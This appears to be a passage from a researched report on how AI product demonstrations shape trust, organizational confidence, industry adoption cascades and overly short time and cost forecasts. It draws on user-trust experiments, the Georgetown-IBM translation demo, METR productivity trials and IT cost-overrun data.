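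### Which comes first, successes or errors

A demonstration is often the first time buyers see a system work, so it could influence how they interpret what they see later. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested this with a simulated AI system that named insects and other arthropods in photographs. The system was right on 19 of 40 images (47.5%) and highlighted the parts of each picture that supposedly justified its answer.

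The researchers analyzed results from 111 people. Some had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Everyone saw the same 40 images, but half saw all the system's correct answers first and half saw all its errors first. Participants had to judge for themselves whether each answer was right, and they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five images.

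| Group | Successes first | Errors first |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Trust started high and fell as errors appeared | Trust started low and rose only slightly |
| Novices | Trust stayed high | Trust stayed high |

Among the experts who saw the successes first, 21 of 28 said afterwards that their trust started high and then declined. This is encouraging for a company whose staff know the work well, because a good first impression did not stop these experts from noticing and reacting to the errors.

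The experts who saw the errors first were much less flexible. Only 8 of 27 said their trust had increased, although the system made no mistakes towards the end. Another 11 said they did not trust it, and five said their trust had fallen. One expert noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system because its early mistakes were "too scandalous."

Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both conditions, and the order made no significant difference to their trust. This is probably because they couldn't recognize the errors. Someone who can't tell a brown argus butterfly from a metalmark can't tell whether the system has labeled one correctly, and may think it performed well even when it failed in 21 of 40 attempts.

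The experiment only partly supports the idea that a polished demonstration creates lasting overconfidence, because the experts corrected their good first impression and the novices were overconfident even without one. The experiment also used a single task of about 20 minutes and a system that, unlike most real products, was either always right or always wrong for long stretches.

People who learn whether a system was right adjust their trust much more sensibly than the novices did. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognize pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, they learned whether their final answer was correct, then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

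Correct advice raised trust by between 1.2 and 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by between 3.7 and 5.0, so one failure canceled out roughly three successes. By the end, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Trust was therefore higher for more accurate aids, although the ratings are not estimates of accuracy. Wrong advice lowered trust less when people had ignored it and got the answer right.

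Most directors watching the customer-support agent are like the novices. They may not know the company's rules on vouchers and customs charges, so a wrong refund could look as convincing as a right one. An employee who handles refunds every day would be more likely to spot the mistake, so it makes sense to invite one to the demonstration.

Even regular users can explain away an AI system's failures. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. When it did not return what they wanted, participants often blamed their own wording. They also trusted answers more when they came with citations, without feeling any need to check the citations. The sample was small and came from one university, but a buyer who has seen a presenter get perfect results with rehearsed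 prompts has an obvious reason to blame their own wording too.

Experts who first tried AI too early can make the opposite mistake and trust it too little. A head of customer service who tried a poor chatbot in 2023 may still distrust such systems in late 2026, after several generations of better models, much as the entomologists distrusted a system that had stopped making errors. A good demonstration might help correct this distrust, provided a proper test follows.

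## How confidence spreads within and between organizations

In a large company, the people who approve a rollout may never see the demonstration. They rely on reports from colleagues who saw it, and sometimes on the news that a competitor has bought the system.

### How caveats disappear

When someone draws a conclusion from evidence and reports only the conclusion, readers cannot tell how uncertain it was. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*.

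Suppose an analyst watches the vendor demonstrate the customer-support agent, and word of it reaches the board through three reports.

| From and to | Text of the report |
|---|---|
| Analyst to head of customer service | "The agent resolved all four requests, including a difficult foreign refund. The vendor chose the requests and used a tidy copy of our customer database. We did not see a customer who had the facts wrong." |
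| Head of customer service to chief operating officer | "The agent resolved every request we saw, including a difficult foreign refund. We should still try it on our own data." |
| Chief operating officer to board | "Customer service has assessed the agent and is confident that it can handle refunds." |

The head of customer service cut details that a senior executive seemed unlikely to need, and the chief operating officer shortened the rest. Nobody lied, but the directors will probably take "assessed" to mean that someone ran a test, when someone only watched four requests being handled.

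Small omissions add up. If the analyst lists four caveats and the two later writers each keep a given caveat 60% of the time, that caveat has a 36% chance of reaching the board. The chance that all four reach it is under 2%.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a board doesn't have time to read every analyst's notes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains that some experts also leave out uncertainty on purpose, because they feel that stating it explicitly would convey more precision than they have. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is. In this case, all three reports could easily have included the words "four requests, all chosen by the vendor".

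Readers can also receive a caveat without seeing why it matters. In *Technological Frames*, Orlikowski and Gash (1993) studied the assumptions and expectations that different groups have about the same technology. Engineers tend to see a tool to design and adjust, managers expect it to change the business and bring financial returns, and users want help with their immediate tasks. An engineer who reads that the agent ran on a tidy copy of the database may think of the months of work needed on the real one, while a director may see the caveat as a technicality.

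In his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in missile guidance, which he called the "certainty trough." The people who built the systems knew their weaknesses, and outsiders hostile to the program doubted the systems too. The most certain were people in between, who were committed to the program but did not produce the knowledge behind it. An executive who sponsors an AI project without doing the technical work is in much the same position.

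### What the sponsor gains from approval

The person who writes the second or third report often wants the project to go ahead. The manager who champions a project gets a bigger budget and some credit as soon as the board approves it. Any failure comes later, and many of the consequences fall on customers, support staff and whoever is running the department by then.

Suppose that a rollout earns the company $1 million if it works and loses $3 million if it fails. The company should approve it only if the chance of failure is below 25%. Suppose also that approval is worth $50,000 to the sponsor in pay and prospects, that blame for a failure would cost the sponsor $200,000, and that the sponsor has a 50% chance of changing jobs before anyone assigns blame. A failure then costs the sponsor $100,000 on average, so the sponsor can expect to gain from approval whenever the chance of failure is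 below 50%. If the chance of failure is 40%, approval earns the sponsor $10,000 on average and loses the company $600,000.

A sponsor in this position can raise confidence without saying anything false, just by choosing which caveats to keep, although some sponsors also submit budgets they know to be too low. Others, such as security reviewers and company lawyers, have the opposite incentive. They may be blamed for a failure but get little credit for a success, so they tend to object even to good projects. Whether an organization ends up too confident therefore depends partly on who sees the analyst's original notes.

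### Do executives think more of AI than workers do?

If confidence grows as it moves up an organization, executives should have a higher opinion of AI than the people who work under them. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports the results for those who use AI at least a few times a year. In this group, leaders were more likely than individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to call AI's effect on their productivity extremely positive.

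Two companies that advise businesses on AI found larger gaps. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 people and asked regular AI users how much time they saved. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. EMARKETER's *AI Doesn't Offer Substantial Time Savings for the Majority of Employees* (2026) dates the fieldwork to between late September and early November 2025. People Matters reports Section's figures for time saved by job level.

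| Survey | What respondents reported | Leaders or executives | Employees who manage nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Extremely positive effect on own productivity | 21% | 13% |
| BCG | AI saves them at least a workday a week | 60% | 42% |
| Section | AI saves them more than 12 hours a week | 19% | 2% |

These gaps do not prove that leaders are overconfident. All three questions were about the respondent's own work, and AI may really help leaders more because so much of their job is writing, planning and analysis, which is the explanation Kemp gives. Leaders also use AI more. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders used it frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of individual contributors. Gallup also found a gap in organizations that provide AI tools, where the figures were 67% and 46%.

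Section also asked how AI policy and adoption were going at respondents' companies, which executives and workers ought to agree on. Top executives were more positive than individual contributors by 31 to 53 percentage points, depending on the question. That looks much more like a difference in perception. However, Section sells software and services for closing this gap, and its published method does not mention pairing executives with workers at the same companies. Executives at companies doing well with AI may also have been more willing to respond.

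The most careful survey of executives suggests that they are rather sober about AI's effects so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. A PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, also described by People Matters, found that 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. However, Baslandze and colleagues did find productivity gains among the executives they surveyed.

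Executives are optimistic mostly about AI's future effects, and only moderately so. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%, and it is too early to tell which group is right about the direction.

The same survey found that executives use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter do not use it at all. Many of them must be basing their expectations largely on what other people tell them.

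### Information cascades

Confidence can spread between competing firms. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model in which a whole industry can make the same mistake even though every firm reasons correctly.

In the model, firms decide one after another whether to adopt something like an AI agent. The agent is either worth buying or not, and at the start both are equally likely. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time. It can see what earlier firms chose, but not what their trials showed. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm tosses a coin.

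The first firm has only its own trial to go on, so it follows the result. The second firm has its own trial and can also see the first firm's choice. If the two agree, the second firm makes the same choice. If they conflict, they cancel out and the second firm tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two firms both buy. This has a 48% probability if the agent is worth buying (0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4 / 2) and 28% if it is not (0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6 / 2), which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.71. Suppose the third firm's own trial then goes badly. A bad trial has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, and multiplying the two ratios gives 1.14. The probability that the agent is worth buying is still 53%, so the third firm buys it despite its own bad trial.

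The fourth firm can work out that the third would have bought the agent regardless of its own trial results. It therefore learns nothing from the third purchase and is in the same position as the third firm was, as is every firm after it. This pattern is called an information cascade. Even if a hundred firms buy the agent, their purchases provide no more evidence than the first two did.

If the agent is not worth buying, 37% of cascades still settle on buying it. The first two firms both buy it 28% of the time and both decline 48% of the time. In the other 24% of cases they split, their evidence cancels out, and the process starts again with the next pair. The share of cascades that end up wrong is therefore 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48). The table compares this with a single firm that follows its own trial, and with 25 firms that share their results and go with the majority.

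| Each trial is right | One firm alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | The majority of 25 shared trials is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | Under 0.1% |

When each firm's own evidence is right 60% of the time, an industry that copies its earliest members does barely better than a single firm deciding alone. Together the firms have plenty of evidence, but most of it never influences anyone's choice.

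The model also predicts underconfidence. By the same arithmetic, 37% of cascades about a good agent end with everyone refusing it, so a couple of early rejections could keep a useful system out of an industry for years.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose one firm publishes a bad trial result after the first two purchases. The next firm starts from the odds of 1.14 calculated above, and if its own trial also goes badly, the odds fall to 0.76, a probability of 43%. It declines, and later firms can again learn from earlier firms' decisions. Cascades should be rarer in real markets than in the model, because firms hear about some of one another's results and can choose how much to buy, which reveals more about their private evidence than a yes or no.

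### A hundred firms, one demonstration

The model overstates how much independent evidence AI buyers have, though. Each firm in the model runs its own trial, but many real firms have only watched the same launch video or heard the same keynote speech.

The formula for effective sample size applies to firms as well as to requests. If 100 firms each assess an agent and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, together they have about as much evidence as two independent firms. Another thousand firms would add almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed two at that correlation. If all 100 firms watched the same recording and did nothing else, they have only one piece of evidence between them.

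Sharing opinions openly would fix an information cascade, but it does not fix overconfidence that comes from everyone seeing the same demonstration. A video of an AI agent's best of five private attempts is almost no evidence of reliability, however many people watch it. A chief executive who hears about the agent from three colleagues, a consultant and a friend at another company may feel that the evidence is getting stronger, even though all of them saw the same video.

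Suppose the directors considering the customer-support agent think there is a 50% chance it is worth buying, then learn that three competitors have bought it. If each competitor bought it because of its own trial, and such trials are right 60% of the time, the directors should raise their estimate to 77% (odds of 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1). If the second and third competitors copied the first, they should raise it only to 60%. The directors would learn more by calling to find out how the competitors decided than by hearing of a fourth purchase.

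### Legitimacy and fashion

A firm can also copy its competitors without believing that the product works. In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that when organizations are unsure what to do, they model themselves on others in their field that they see as more legitimate or successful. Regulators, powerful customers, and professionals who share a training and move between employers can also make organizations more alike.

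A bank whose investors keep asking about its AI strategy may benefit from announcing that it is using agents, even if the agents do little. A failure may also harm its managers less if every other bank failed in the same way.

In the 1990s, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson described management fashions as fairly short-lived collective beliefs that a certain technique is at the forefront of rational management. Consultants, business schools and the business press compete to spot and promote these techniques, and managers adopt them partly to look up to date.

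Some of the surveys above came from companies in this business. BCG's report ends with five imperatives for chief executives, and the web page for Section's report ends with a button for booking a demo. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that their own organizations are falling behind, though this doesn't make the survey numbers wrong.

Cascades, legitimacy and fashion can all produce the same series of purchases, but they should respond differently to bad news. A credible report that the agent fails one request in five could break a cascade, because the firms in it bought the agent believing that it worked. The report would matter much less to a bank that bought the agent to reassure investors, as long as the investors did not read it. A fashion can end without any bad news, once the technique is so common that adopting it no longer makes a manager look advanced.

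In practice the motives mix, and an executive may not know which one matters most. A rough test is whether the company would still buy the system if it had to keep the purchase secret.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how collective expectations rise and fall comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995. It is a curve with time along the bottom and expectations up the side, and it has five stages:

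1. In the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, use is growing, but there is still "more hype than proof," as Gartner puts it.
3. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the excitement wears off and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. On the Slope of Enlightenment, the technology improves and users learn where it helps.
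5. On the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream users adopt it.

The shape comes from combining two simpler curves. One shows enthusiasm shooting up and collapsing, and the other shows the technology itself maturing slowly.

Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places agentic AI at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. In Gartner's survey of technology executives, 17% of organizations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the steepest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey. Gartner considers fully autonomous agents unready for most business uses. It also warns against treating agentic AI as a single technology, because its components are at different stages of the hype cycle.

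If those plans are real, many organizations will soon make decisions about agents based on the experience of far fewer, and those conditions favor a cascade. But adoption is also growing quickly. In BCG's survey, the share of regular AI users who said their organization had integrated agents into its workflows rose from 13% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, while another 50% said it was using them only experimentally. BCG surveyed individuals who already used AI often, so its figures are not comparable with Gartner's.

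Researchers have found little support for the curve as a general law. In a 2010 conference paper, Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer criticized it for merging public enthusiasm and technical maturity, two different quantities, into a single line. In 2016, Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's own records for hype cycles and found inconsistencies. They thought hype, disappointment and recovery were worth studying, but not necessarily with this model.

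The vertical axis is a particular problem because expectations have no agreed unit. An analyst who places a technology at the peak is predicting that its reputation will fall, and that prediction is hard to disprove because the curve does not specify how deep the trough will be or how long it will last.

A buyer who takes the curve literally may also reject a good system because agents are at the peak and the buyer expects a crash, or keep a bad one because it has reached the trough and the buyer expects a recovery. Many technologies disappear instead of recovering, and a curve based on the survivors makes disappointment look more temporary than it is.

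### Promises that pay for themselves

Sociologists who study technological expectations, among them Harro van Lente and Nik Brown, argue that promises about a technology help to create the reality they are later measured against. Gartner's phrase "inflated expectations" suggests instead that this reality is fixed. A promise attracts money, staff and allies, which may make it come true. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling about every two years. Chip makers planned their research around it, which helped to keep it accurate.

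Suppose the vendor of the customer-support agent needs $10 million to raise the agent's success rate from 80% to 95%, and each customer pays $500,000. If 20 companies believe the demonstration and sign contracts, the vendor can afford the work and all 20 get roughly what they thought they were buying. If only 12 sign, the vendor can't afford it, and those companies get an agent that still fails one request in five.

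This differs from a cascade, in which a bad agent stays bad no matter how many organizations buy it. Here, the directors would be right to sign if they expected 19 other boards to do the same. The demonstration misrepresents the present in both cases, but in this one it also brings about the future it depicts.

AI as a whole has probably benefited from this process. Investors who were excited by early systems paid for the computing power behind later ones, which are far better. This is strong evidence that hype isn't pure waste. But an individual buyer may not benefit, because the money that improves the field may go to a different vendor. Each of the 20 companies would also do better to let the others pay for the improvements and sign up afterwards, and if enough of them wait, the vendor never raises the money.

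### When following others makes sense

Copying a competitor can be a good decision. In the cascade model, each firm follows the others because doing so gives it a better chance of choosing correctly than relying on its own trial, even if that chance rises only from 60% to 63%.

The advantage is much larger when the competitor knows more. Suppose a rival bought the agent after testing it on thousands of its own requests, using a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time. That purchase has a likelihood ratio of 9. A firm whose own quick trial went badly should still put the chance that the agent is worth buying at 86%, assuming that the rival's customers ask for similar things. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, so early adopters may be good firms to imitate. But productive firms may also try every new technology early and be able to absorb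 the losses when a purchase fails.

Early adopters also learn things that nobody can learn from a demonstration, such as which requests the agent handles badly and when employees should step in. Gallup found that 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes thought it made them more productive, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Some of that difference may come from practice, though people whose work suits AI will also find more uses for it.

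In BCG's survey, 53% of respondents at companies that were redesigning work or building new businesses around AI saved at least a day a week, compared with 31% at companies that only handed out tools. A company that waits can copy some of what others learned, but it will still have to redesign its own refund process and train its own staff.

The news that three competitors have bought the agent gives the directors more reason to start using it early with employees checking its answers, but little additional reason to remove those employees, unless the competitors have done so too and will share their error rates.

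## How demonstrations shorten forecasts of time and cost

Suppose the directors approve the customer-support agent on the condition that employees check its answers. The operations manager must then estimate its launch date and cost. Because the directors have already watched the agent issue a refund, the manager proposes a launch in three months and a budget of $1 million.

People often underestimate the time and cost of their own projects, even for ordinary work, despite knowing that similar projects overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979.

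### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting. Someone taking the inside view thinks through the project's steps, who will do them and how long each should take. Someone taking the outside view looks at how long similar projects took. People planning their own work usually take the inside view, and their plans leave out delays that nobody foresaw.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) illustrates this with Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum. They expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none had finished in under seven years, yet his own forecast had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took eight years.

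Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honors theses, which were nearly finished. The average prediction was 33.9 days and the average thesis took 55.5, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Only 30% of the students met their own prediction. The researchers also asked for a date assuming that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by then.

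The predictions were still useful, because students who predicted longer times generally took longer (a correlation of 0.77). A later student who guessed 30 days could have made a decent forecast by multiplying that guess by 1.64 (55.5 / 33.9), which gives 49 days.

In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that people making predictions thought mostly about their plans and blamed earlier delays on one-off causes. The bias disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect their past experience to the prediction. People predicting someone else's completion time overestimated it, so the board might want a second forecast from a manager in another department.

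### What looks like polish

A working demonstration encourages people to take the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own project. Because the agent already seems to do its job, the remaining work looks minor, but for the customer-support agent it includes at least five tasks.

| Job | At the demonstration | Before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | The requests fitted the rules | Decide what the agent does when a customer is mistaken, or when two refund policies conflict |
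| Data access | A tidy copy of the customer database | Merge duplicate records and get permission to use the real ones |
| Integration | The screen showed a refund | Connect the agent to the payment, courier and accounting systems |
| Monitoring | The whole board was watching | Build logs and alerts, and give someone the time to read them |
| Handling errors | There were none | Write a procedure for reversing wrong refunds and telling customers |

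If the company did all five jobs and repeated the demonstration, the directors would see no difference, which makes the jobs easy to underestimate. All five also have to be ready by the launch date. If each has an 80% chance of being ready by then, and delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready is only 33%, because the probabilities multiply as they do across the steps of a long task.

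Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model much weaker than newer ones, could often write the core of a software change correctly. But they typically left out important documentation and key tests, and broke the project's style rules. Anyone who had watched one of those changes run would have thought it was finished.

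No experiment seems to have tested whether watching a demonstration shortens people's forecasts. The best evidence that it can is historical.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences on a keyboard, and a computer printed English translations almost at once. According to Hutchins's (2004) reconstruction in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, IBM and Georgetown University had given the system 250 vocabulary items (word stems and endings) and six rules. The system translated more than 60 sentences, mostly about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes."

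The rules matched numerical codes attached to the words. For example, the Russian for "major general" puts "general" first. In the dictionary, *gyeneral* had the code 21 and *mayor* had the code 110. When the program reached a word coded 110, it checked whether the previous word was coded 21 and, if so, swapped the two.

The newspapers reported that the system was small, but they also printed forecasts by Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side. He thought machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years." He also reportedly thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which meant only 17 times as many rules for 80 times the vocabulary.

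Dostert's team had chosen sentences that avoided most of the difficulties of Russian. They included no questions, negatives or second clauses, and nearly every verb was in the third person. No word had more than two possible translations. The 20 or so sentences on other topics impressed journalists most, and the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. Expanding the system would therefore have meant dealing with nearly all the exceptions for the first time.

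When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned it and had to start again. A forecast based on finishing the existing system would not have allowed for this.

Ten years of disappointing results led the project's funders to appoint a committee, known as ALPAC. It reported in 1966 that there was no prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding for the field largely ended. According to Hutchins, one of the committee's main arguments was that people had to edit the output of Georgetown's later systems heavily, whereas the 1954 output had needed no editing. Because this compared real systems with a showcase, the demonstration that had once made people too optimistic also helped to make them too pessimistic about the field.

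### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, came to believe that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His best-known example, from 1960, is the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader who knows that a child has been looking for a toy box understands that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a computer all the knowledge of this kind it would need. He also warned that getting from nothing to a poor result is usually much easier than getting from a poor result to a good one.

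Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early AI research, credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first-step fallacy," the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that more of the same work will eventually get there. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart's joke that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

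In describing the march of nines, Karpathy assumed that a long path leads from the demonstration to the product. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus, who warned of the first-step fallacy, thought there might be no path from that starting point at all.

Machine translation eventually succeeded. In the 1970s, a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts, which use even fewer kinds of sentences than chemistry does. Google launched a free general service in 2006, 52 years after the demonstration, and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. Both versions learned from huge collections of translated text instead of following rules written by linguists. Today's language models can correctly interpret the sentence about the box in the pen.

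Bar-Hillel was wrong that the goal was impossible, but reaching it took about half a century longer than Dostert predicted. The warning about first steps was still right, because the systems that eventually worked used almost nothing from the six rules.

### Forecasts by people who use AI tools

Dostert had never used a finished translation system. But a trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that even people who use an AI tool every day could make badly wrong forecasts of its effects.

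Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had saved them 20%.

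Outside experts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine learning specialists 38%. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They mainly misjudged the effect of AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

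The researchers warned against generalizing from the slowdown. These programmers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left AI less room to help. The plausible range for the slowdown was also wide, from 2% to 39% more time.

The results changed within a year. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

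The true saving was probably larger, because the programmers who valued AI most were the least willing to take part. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their forecasts therefore gave some indication of where AI would help.

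People's own estimates remain far higher than these figures. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks, such as building a dashboard, that they would not otherwise have thought worth the time. A manager who relied on the speed figure would cut a 12-week project to four weeks, while the value figures would give six to nine.

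Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. That is good evidence of progress between models, but the pilot did not measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

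### The efficiency-gain illusion

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on very small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another did them.

| | Predicted | Actual |
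|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Using the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks the chatbot made people about ten seconds slower. People predicted their unaided time almost exactly and misjudged only their time with the chatbot, so this error differs from the usual planning fallacy. Writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than the 43.3 seconds they had expected the whole task to take.

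Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In another of the experiments, people who had to use it on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had used the chatbot on the first two were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but a newer one would not have made prompts much quicker to type. Still, nobody should apply these ratios to a three-month project. The useful comparison is with the five jobs the board did not see, because in both cases people forecast how fast the AI works and forget the human work around it.

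### Reference class forecasting

The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is to make the outside view the starting point. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presents the first practical use of this method, called reference class forecasting, for the costs of large transport projects. As *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains, it has three steps:

1. Find a group of similar past projects, the reference class.
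2. Work out the distribution of their results, such as actual cost divided by estimated cost.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate.

Other IT projects are a reasonable first reference class for the customer-support agent. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns, which is evidence against the idea that IT budgets are nearly always too low.

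The average project, however, cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few overran enormously. The researchers describe a small job budgeted at $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000. In all, 495 projects, or about 11%, cost more than twice their estimates. Above that point the costs follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. The researchers' fit implies that the chance of costing more than x times the estimate is:

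0.106 × (x / 2)^−1.3, for x above 2

With this formula, the directors can adjust the manager's $1 million. The right adjustment depends on what they want the budget for.

| Purpose of the budget | Multiplier | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of being enough | 1.0 | $1.0 million |
| The average cost over many such projects | 1.8 | $1.8 million |
| An 11% chance of running over | 2.0 | $2.0 million |
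| A 5% chance of running over | 3.6 | $3.6 million |
| A 1% chance of running over | 12.3 | $12.3 million |

The last rows are more useful as a reason to decide in advance when to stop than as a guide to budgeting, because no sensible board would set aside $12.3 million for a $1 million project. The fitted curve also implies that projects in the tail, about one in nine, cost an average of 8.7 times their estimates. They therefore account for about half of the average cost ratio of 1.8 (0.106 × 8.7 = 0.92). An AI project using IBM's Watson at a cancer center in Texas later ended up in the tail too.

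Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the worst overruns come from connections between components. In their computer simulation, a problem in one component could set off problems in others. An agent that reads customer records, issues refunds and tracks parcels depends on at least three other systems, so integration may be the task most likely to cause a severe cost overrun.

The true picture is probably somewhat worse than these figures. The data leave out canceled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to provide data. Those 29 may have been better managed than the rest.

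### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

A manager may also propose $1 million while privately expecting to spend $2 million. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and distinguishes it from optimism, which also causes bad forecasts. *Survival of the Unfittest* similarly distinguishes planners who want accurate estimates from those who think optimistic ones are necessary to get a project started. Reference class forecasting helps planners who want accuracy, but the others will resist it or choose a class that supports their estimate. In the IT data, private-sector projects averaged 1.4 times their estimates and supply-chain systems 2.2 times, and the manager could argue that the agent belongs in either class.

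A good demonstration misleads honest planners into low estimates, and it helps dishonest ones justify low estimates to a board that has seen the system work. Dostert may have been a bit of both. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation as a sceptic and returned an enthusiast, but Hutchins thinks attracting funds was probably a more important aim of the demonstration. It did attract funds, but only after more than two years and with help from reports that the Soviet Union was also interested.

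The directors cannot know what the manager privately expects, but they can reward accuracy. If part of the manager's bonus depends on how close the final cost is to the forecast, a manager who privately expects $2 million has a reason to say so. An honest optimist would still have no reason to change the figure. The directors could also ask the engineers for their own estimates before the manager announces one.

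### Does AI have a reference class?

A supporter of the project could object that software from 2002 to 2014 is no guide to AI in December 2026. The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises forecasters to ignore whatever seems special about their own project, because every late project had special reasons to expect to finish early. But it limits this advice to projects that broadly resemble earlier ones, and AI has been changing unusually fast.

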